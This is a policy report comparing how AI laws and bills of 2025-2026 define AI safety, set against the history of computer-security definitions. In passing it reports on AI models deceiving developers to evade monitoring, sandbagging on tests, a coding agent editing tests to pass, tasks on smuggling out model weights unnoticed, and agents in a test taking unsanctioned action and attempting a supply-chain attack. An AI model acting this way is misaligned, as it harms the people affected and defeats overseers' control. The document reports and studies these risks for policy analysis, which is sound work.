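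Spafford listed statistical intrusion detection among the topics that military funders had favoured. Defence sponsors were therefore willing to fund a method very different from proof when it addressed a problem they recognised. The definition seems to have influenced which problems they funded more than which techniques.

### Security that people could use

Saltzer and Schroeder included "psychological acceptability" among their design principles in 1975. They wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely use it correctly. Military users had already shown the need for this in the late 1960s, when people working on ADEPT-50 often locked themselves out of their own files.

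The Orange Book addressed the problem mainly by requiring manuals. Tinto saw that administrators of a complicated system might switch on a protection and then choose another option that silently disabled it. He thought this was probably worse than leaving the protection off, because the administrators would believe they were safe. He still proposed better documentation rather than a design that made the mistake difficult.

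Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon named the subject and set out a programme for it in *User-Centered Security* (1996). They proposed testing secure systems on users, developing security models for systems that were already easy to use, and treating users' needs as a main goal from the start. Zurko brought to this early call for usability her experience of the official approach from working on Digital's VAX security kernel.

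In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested whether people could use PGP 5.0, an encryption program with a modern graphical interface. They asked 12 experienced email users to imagine working for a political campaign and gave them 90 minutes to send its plans to colleagues securely. Only four signed and encrypted a message correctly. Three sent the secret plans unencrypted. Seven encrypted messages with their own public keys instead of their colleagues', so the colleagues could not have read them.

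The PGP study shows that a program can use sound cryptography and still fail to protect people who are trying to use it properly. A proof that PGP met its specification would not have revealed this problem unless the specification had covered what users understood. The study tested only twelve people and one program, so it cannot give a reliable failure rate for secure software in general.

It is unclear whether the official definition caused the 20-year gap between Saltzer and Schroeder's principle and serious research on security usability. The definition gave vendors little reason to test their products on users, and Digital and Honeywell had many other requirements to pay for. But the study of how people use computers became an organised field only in the early 1980s, and banks and software companies were not paying for security usability research either.

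### Who pays when security fails

Ross Anderson of Cambridge University argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that many security failures come from bad incentives, not bad technology. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they bore the losses and so had a reason to spend the money well.

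The same reasoning applies to the 1988 worm, because an infected university computer mostly inconvenienced others on the network, so its owner had too little reason to protect it. Vendors told GAO that sending one repair to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars, while the customers bore the harm from a break-in.

The Defense Department had less need to think about incentives. It owned the secrets and bought the computers, so it both bore the loss from a leak and had the power to prevent one. An economist might have noticed earlier that this was not true of commercial vendors, and that a government rating would not change their incentives much.

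The definition probably had little effect on when this research began. There is no sign that anyone tried to do it in the 1970s or 1980s and gave up because sponsors had defined security differently. Anderson's evidence came from disputes over bank cards, and much of the later work dealt with mass-market software and the commercial internet, which hardly existed before the 1990s.

### Finding flaws without permission

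Roger Schell had a low opinion of what he called "penetrate and patch", the practice of breaking into a system, repairing the holes and trying again. Like the Anderson panel, he argued that a failed attack could not show that a system was secure.

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper puts numbers to this argument. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for ten million hours, 10,000 times as long, can expect to find about 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total, which leaves a 99 percent chance that the attacker's bug is still open.

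The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that every attacker looks for new ones, but many attackers use known ones. In late 1988 intruders broke into several internet sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program, although Berkeley had sent out a repair in October. One of the victims was MITRE, where the Bell–LaPadula model was developed. GAO learned that MITRE had repaired many of its computers but not the one the intruders entered. Finding and fixing flaws could have prevented that break-in, even though it could not make a system penetration-proof.

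This work had low status in official doctrine. Spafford went further, writing that the military had discouraged research in many neglected areas because it feared people would find ways into government systems. He named no projects or officials, so the claim is hard to test. But the government did classify other research that might have helped an attacker, including some work on covert channels.

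Two statutes later had more direct effects. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and cause losses of $1,000 or more. GAO observed that Congress had defined "exceeds authorized access" but not "access". It was unclear, for example, whether someone who sent a virus by email, a permitted way of reaching a computer, had accessed that computer without authorisation.

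At his trial, Morris admitted writing the worm but said he had meant no damage. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in January 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the harm. A well-meaning researcher who tested someone else's computer without permission and accidentally crashed it could therefore be a criminal. In 1996 Congress extended the Act to almost any computer connected to the internet.

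The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 could restrict research even on a product the researcher owned. It prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Its definition of circumvention covers any attempt to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" such a measure without the copyright owner's authority. Congress included exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but the testing exception requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer.

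In 2001 Edward Felten of Princeton University and several colleagues planned to present a paper on weaknesses in the music industry's proposed copy protection, which the industry had invited the public to attack. A letter from an industry representative warned that publication might expose the researchers to legal action under the Act, and they withdrew the paper. They presented it at another conference four months later. This is good evidence of a short delay to one piece of research, but nobody can count the projects that people never started because of the Act.

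Officials have since reduced the risk. In 2015, seventeen years after the copyright rule was enacted, the Librarian of Congress granted a temporary exemption from it for good-faith security research, and later renewed and widened the exemption. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the 1986 Act for such research.

Flaw-finding grew quickly in the meantime. By 2003, according to Spafford, people were reporting 20 to 30 serious flaws a week in widely used software. The two statutes therefore did not suppress the field, but they made some subjects risky to study, especially other people's live systems and copy-protected products. Researchers could be taken to court under the statutes, while the Orange Book could only leave them without a sponsor or a rating.

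## How laws and bills now define AI safety

None of the main laws on advanced AI defines "AI safety". The European Union's AI Act instead defines "systemic risk", while California and New York define "catastrophic risk". Each law places duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which American laws call frontier models, and regulators can seek penalties against companies that neglect them.

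Legislators have defined AI safety by listing harms, by setting a threshold for a model's size or capability, and by specifying how a developer must manage risk. Most laws and bills combine these approaches. The table describes them as of early December 2026.

| Text | Legal status | Who or what it covers | Risk or standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | General-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Systemic risk |
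| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Companies that sign it | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies |
| California's SB 53 | Law; in force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
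| New York's RAISE Act | Law; amended in March 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill; introduced in July 2026, since revised | July text: models above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that rise with the developer's revenue and spending | July text: close to California's |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Safety standards set by the government |
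| Anthropic's proposal | Privately circulated draft | Frontier models and their developers | Imminent risk of harm on California's scale, from three causes |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with California's and New York's.

### Listing the harms

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets out its definitions at the start, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

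- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes risks that arise while a company is developing, storing or using a model internally, so it can cover a model the company never releases. But it excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

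The words "single incident" limit which risks count. If a model could help a terrorist injure 60 people in one release of a toxin, that risk would count, but it probably would not if the likely result were six separate releases that injured ten people each. Lawyers could also argue about whether an AI agent that steals $1.2 billion from thousands of bank accounts has caused one incident or thousands.

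New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold than California's law, with "critical harm" starting at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Their reporting deadlines still differ. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

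Congress could apply much the same definition nationwide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, uses California's numbers and nearly the same three causes. It adds cyber weapons to the first cause and covers any assistance with weapons that is "not publicly available", rather than only expert-level assistance. It also excludes falls in share value from property damage, so losses from a stock market crash would not count, however large.

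The July text differs more in its definition of a critical safety incident, which developers would have to report. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July text has no such condition for either event. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Officials would therefore learn about near misses as well as disasters.

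Both texts also count it as an incident, which the developer must report, when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The clause brings into law a central concern of alignment researchers, who have studied this kind of deception for years. But developers still have to judge when an isolated lie or evasion materially increases the risk of mass casualties.

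Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a narrower proposal in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes that a model commits on its own.

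The word "imminent" may be a bigger restriction than the shorter list. An evaluator might show that a model can help design a pathogen but be unable to show that anybody is about to use it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already is. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June.

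Any list of harms also needs terms that regulators can apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on another federal proposal, cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

### Setting a size or capability

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities rather than by a list of disasters. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that rely on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths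 and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models" (quoted in Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*). This standard rises as models improve, but it would be hard to apply if officials had to compare every new model with the best existing ones. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is still 10²⁵ operations in the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the Act's consolidated text of July 2026.

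A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, by the number of tokens, the fragments of text in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This model would be above the European threshold, but it would need more than eight times as much compute to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and the July FRONTIER bill. The calculation shows how much compute went into training, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. A developer with better data or methods could train a more capable model with less compute.

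The EU allows for such errors in both directions. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company may then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists these criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the data set. The Commission must amend the thresholds when technical progress requires it.

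Under the July FRONTIER text, by contrast, a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official would have to consider gains in algorithm and hardware efficiency, but these gains can also make dangerous capabilities cheaper to produce, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. The drafters may have wanted to protect small companies from expanding regulation, but this rule could leave a small yet dangerous model outside the law until Congress acted again.

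The American texts also use financial thresholds to decide which companies have the most duties. California and New York set the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million. In the July FRONTIER text, a "large" developer has both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A "very large" one has both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. A research company that spent $12 billion on training but had sold nothing would therefore not count as large, although its models might be among the most capable.

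Some bills focus on particular capabilities. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

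A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal officials to test advanced AI systems and draw up a plan for permanent oversight. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the plan would have to analyse capabilities and behaviours such as self-replication, automated AI development and "scheming behaviors". This wording is unusually close to the language of alignment research, and it covers behaviour that officials might want to understand before it has harmed anyone.

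### The four risks in the European Code

The EU's definition is so broad that companies need more guidance on what to test. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies it. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Code to 10 July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance in some other way. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess:

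- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, including help for people who want to develop or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code links this to misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals, among other things.
- **Cyber offence**, such as discovering software flaws or automating attacks.
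- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, especially those of large populations or important decision-makers.

The California definition covers manipulation only if it leads to one of the listed disasters. The Code also covers loss of control more broadly, because signatories must study tendencies that could lead to it even if they have not linked those tendencies to 50 deaths.

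Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those that could arise from how models behave and how people use them. They set the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable, run evaluations, and give the EU's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. Their tests must draw out a model's full abilities at least as well as the state of the art does, and minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly. In most cases, signatories also need independent outside evaluators.

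The Act itself requires model evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Companies must document these tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. A company that refuses to sign the Code must therefore still produce evidence, but it has more freedom to argue about which risks and methods matter.

### Specifying the developer's process

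California mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The company sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

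The law leaves the contents of these procedures largely to the companies. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version, which still had a 100-death threshold, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". This still fairly describes the enacted framework requirement. One company could set a strict threshold for pausing a release and another a lax one, and both could comply. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its published framework.

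New York's amendments moved its law closer to this approach. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original Act required a "safety and security protocol" with testing procedures, cybersecurity measures, and protections to reduce the risk of critical harm. The amended Act replaces this protocol with a published framework like California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

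These duties give officials more information than they had before, and public frameworks let outsiders compare companies. A framework is weaker as assurance, because a company can follow a procedure perfectly even if the procedure fails to detect the danger. The July FRONTIER text tries to deal with this by separating two kinds of outside review:

- Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they were complying with their own frameworks.
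- Very large developers would also need an assessment of whether their frameworks and precautions were good enough, from an "independent verification organization" that the government had licensed.

Each organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan proposing its own benchmarks and methods. The Commerce Department could grant the licence only if it found every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if technical change made the methods obsolete. This is nearly the opposite of the Orange Book, which fixed the functions and evidence required for each rating. Letting applicants propose their own methods would give researchers room to develop better tests, but officials would have to judge those methods before anyone knew how well the methods predicted disasters.

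Under the July text, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but carry a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss would be $5 billion, so it would pass a simple comparison of averages. The text requires assessors to consider both the probability and the size of the harm, but it gives no method for estimating either or for comparing money with lives. Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

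Even supporters of the July bill acknowledged that the science was immature. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting it, argued for private verifiers on the grounds that "the tests don't exist yet". Verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill still let developers make the initial decision to release a dangerous model. It also warned that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the market for verifiers would take years to establish.

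### The federal choices in December 2026

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without her former co-sponsor, Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft. None of the three would override stronger state laws. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards.

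Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Nearly three months before the bill appeared in December, Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Under a licensing system like this, a model would in practice count as safe if the regulator accepted the evidence as sufficient for approval.

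The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Its sponsors, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and the discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes the bill's requirements as a minimum that states could exceed. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and it would provide for civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

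Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft therefore treats the speed of development as a safety issue in itself, whereas the California definition covers speed only if it contributes to a listed disaster.

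Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Officials would need some of that time to write standards, because a requirement to pass a test has little effect until someone chooses the test. But companies might release several generations of models in the meantime, and the emergency powers would be the main federal protection during that period.

### A new name and a voluntary accord

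On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of artificial intelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but an agency following the order would also use the new name for ordinary AI. The order could confuse readers of government documents without changing which companies have legal duties.

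On the same day, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, so breaking them would not violate a statute, whereas ignoring SB 53 would. On 3 December, Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

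The Accord's recent steps define safety mainly by the developer's process. Under its schedule, companies choose auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. The auditors could start by checking existing company policies, but they may have to revise their work once the government decides what good controls look like.

### How six research problems fare

The table compares the definitions by what each would lead a company to study. "Requires" means that a company covered by the text would have to do some work on the problem. "Rewards" means that progress on the problem would help the company comply, although it could use other methods. "Ignores" means that the definition gives the company little or no reason to work on the problem. These ratings are interpretations of the clauses, and regulators may read the clauses differently.

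Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended. For example, a coding agent might edit a test so that its faulty program passes. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Slow loss of human influence means that people hand over so much economic, political and cultural decision-making to AI that they can no longer take it back, even though no single event causes the change.

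| Research problem | EU Act and Code | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Other federal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-misuse testing | **Requires:** the Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | **Requires:** weapons are a listed cause, and frameworks must cover capability thresholds | **Requires:** weapons in section 2(6); testing against thresholds in section 4(a) | **Requires:** Anthropic's draft lists biological weapons and provides for outside evaluations |
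| Reward hacking | **Rewards:** the Code links loss of control to misalignment | **Ignores,** unless it leads to a listed harm or subverts oversight | **Ignores,** unless it falls under section 2(6) or the deception clause in 2(7)(D) | **Rewards:** the SAFE AI draft makes developers liable for models' unintended actions |
| Models that hide their goals | **Requires:** the Code covers deception and tests that models may try to defeat | **Requires:** frameworks must cover circumvention of oversight; developers must report some deception | **Requires:** section 4(a) covers identifying incidents, which include deception under 2(7)(D) | **Requires:** the Hawley–Blumenthal bill names "scheming behaviors" as a subject for analysis of federal tests |
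| Interpretability | **Rewards:** the Code suggests making models' written reasoning transparent as one possible safeguard | **Rewards,** weakly: developers choose their own assessment methods | **Rewards:** verifiers propose their own methods under section 3(c) | **Rewards,** if evaluators accept it as evidence under the SAFE AI draft or the MONITOR Act |
| Failures among many interacting agents | **Rewards:** the Code treats interactions between AI systems as a source of risk | **Ignores,** unless a frontier model materially contributes to a listed harm in one incident | **Ignores,** with the same exception, under section 2(6) | **Rewards:** liability under the SAFE AI draft could cover some unintended harm to third parties |
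| Slow loss of human influence | **Rewards,** weakly: systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole | **Ignores:** the harm must come from a single incident | **Ignores:** section 2(6) has the same condition | **Rewards,** in part: the SAFE AI draft allows minimum levels of human oversight |

Weapons testing is the most firmly established part of these laws and bills because it concerns a specific harm and a capability that evaluators can examine before release. Developers can test whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task, compare the result with a threshold and report it. The duties in the enacted state laws also cover research on hidden goals, although there is much less agreement on how to tell whether a model has them. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing and following a reasonable monitoring plan, even if it could not prove that its model was honest.

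A definition based on outcomes can miss early warnings such as reward hacking. A coding agent that edits its tests hasn't attacked anyone or evaded control in the sense that SB 53 requires. A company might still investigate because it wants reliable software, or because similar cheating could be dangerous in a more capable model. But SB 53 doesn't separately require it to, whereas the Code at least makes misalignment part of an investigation into loss of control.

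The gap is wider for failures among many agents. Suppose trading agents from several companies react to one another and cause $2 billion in losses, although each follows its instructions. The event falls outside California's list unless one of them carries out a cyberattack, commits something like theft or evades control. European officials could investigate whether the models created a systemic risk, but they would have to trace harm from the agents' interaction back to the capabilities of particular models.

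The gradual loss of human influence is the hardest problem for the American definitions to cover. No court could identify the day a society delegated too much to AI, and the damage might never show up as deaths or property claims. The broader European wording could cover the problem, but none of the Code's four named risks describes it directly. A company could therefore meet the Code's specific testing requirements while doing little research on how its products change people's ability to govern themselves.

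## Signs that official definitions are steering alignment research

The main legal duties on frontier AI have applied only since August 2025. But governments were already funding and doing AI safety research, and Britain and the United States have each changed the stated purpose of that research. If official definitions influence alignment research through money, ratings, permission or vocabulary, as they influenced computer security, the first signs should appear in the effects of these changes. So far the new definitions have clearly changed the names and remits of government bodies, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what researchers elsewhere study.

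### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four subjects for its first tests:

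- the help that AI could give to criminals and other attackers
- effects on society, including privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of models' safeguards
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

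Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to the UK Parliament, he said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which put bias and discrimination among the first things to test. But ministers kept loss of control in the remit. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February, the government warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

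The UK AI Security Institute's new research programme, *Our Research Agenda*, followed in May 2025 and listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science with dangerous uses, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It kept manipulation from the 2023 plan but no longer named privacy or discrimination. The institute gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced models made them worse.

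Alignment fell within this remit because the institute treated a model that escapes control as a security threat. Its autonomous systems team had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could replicate itself across the internet. In one task, the model had to complete a legitimate job while smuggling out a copy of a model's weights without another AI noticing. The team also planned to study how inclined models were to act in seriously misaligned ways, not just whether they could.

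The American institute changed more. It belonged to NIST, the civilian standards agency, and had agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to study how to evaluate models' capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. NIST quoted the institute's director at the time as saying the work would "advance the science of AI safety".

In March 2025 NIST rewrote its agreement with the outside scientists it worked with. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed a reference to developing tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic material.

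This is the most direct attempt in either country to change researchers' vocabulary, and the last deletion went beyond vocabulary by removing a research task. It doesn't show that the scientists obeyed, because someone who had been testing models for dangerous behaviour could have continued and called the work security or measurement.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told CAISI to concentrate its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told CAISI to compare American and adversaries' AI systems and to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

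The word "demonstrable" favours some research problems over others. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by having it find some. Hidden goals are much harder to demonstrate, because a model that has them may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. The statement mentioned "covert, malicious behavior", but only as a possible danger in adversaries' systems. Much the same methods could expose a backdoor in a foreign model and deception in an American one, so this definition may restrict the purpose of the work more than the techniques. The military's definition seems to have had the same effect on intrusion detection in the 1980s.

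### CAISI in 2026

NIST had also set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety, and in late May 2026 it announced a new name for the group. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. Membership had grown from about 200 to about 280, but FedScoop wrote that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing, so the change may have redirected little research.

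CAISI's position became less settled. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In July its director resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described as "tiny", still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research.

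A small body with no permanent head would struggle to steer a research field, whatever its remit. Its silence also makes it hard to judge how the 2025 definition has affected its own work. Historians of computer security have the same trouble with classified papers, but they know roughly when some of those papers were released.

### What the British institute published

The UK AI Security Institute has left a better record. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 posts between February 2024 and October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after. The table sorts them by main subject, based on their titles and summaries.

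| Main subject | Before renaming (12 months) | After renaming (20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, control and models acting against instructions | 1 | 16 |
| Cyber-attack and cyber-defence | 1 | 8 |
| Fraud, sexual abuse material and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Persuasion and other effects on users | 1 | 4 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 0 | 2 |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Testing methods, partnerships, broad reviews and other subjects | 22 | 39 |

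The institute's posts support Kyle's claim of continuity better than the 2023 plan does. The institute published nothing mainly about bias even while bias was officially one of its priorities. It began publishing on crime after ministers created a team for it, as one would expect if the new remit mattered. But alignment and control grew most, from 4 percent of the posts to 22 percent, although the announcement of the new name had not mentioned them. The institute also kept studying subjects only loosely connected to security, such as whether chatbots misinform voters and how the phrasing of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the person asking.

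The count is weak evidence because it covers blog posts, not research papers, and many of the posts announce partnerships or software. A short post counts as much as one reporting two years of work. Sorting by title requires judgement, and two posts on whether AI agents can escape or identify their test environments could reasonably move into the first row. The institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The figures cover only one government body, so they can't represent alignment research in general.

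They also do not separate the effect of the new remit from the effect of changes in the technology. Models became much better at working as agents during these 20 months, so there was more misbehaviour to study. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It tightened the security of its tests and then investigated why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. An accident had set part of the institute's alignment research agenda, much as the 1988 worm changed the programme of the main security conference within months.

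### What governments asked researchers to study

Most alignment researchers don't work for either institute, so the definition in a call for research proposals matters more to them than the name of an agency. The main calls with known funding amounts describe their subject in quite different ways.

| Call | Money | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US, 2023) | $20 million planned; $10.9 million in the first awards, to 11 projects | Safety, including "robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to tail-risks" |
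| Systemic AI safety grants (UK, 2024) | Up to £200,000 each; 20 awards | Protecting society "from present and future harms" |
| Challenge Fund (UK, 2025) | £5 million; £50,000 to £200,000 each | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience |
| Alignment Project (UK-led, 2025) | Over £27 million, to some 60 projects | Preventing AI actions that "pose risks to our collective security" |
| Safeguarded AI, machine-learning phase (UK, 2025) | £18 million, for a single team | The machine-learning part of a larger programme |

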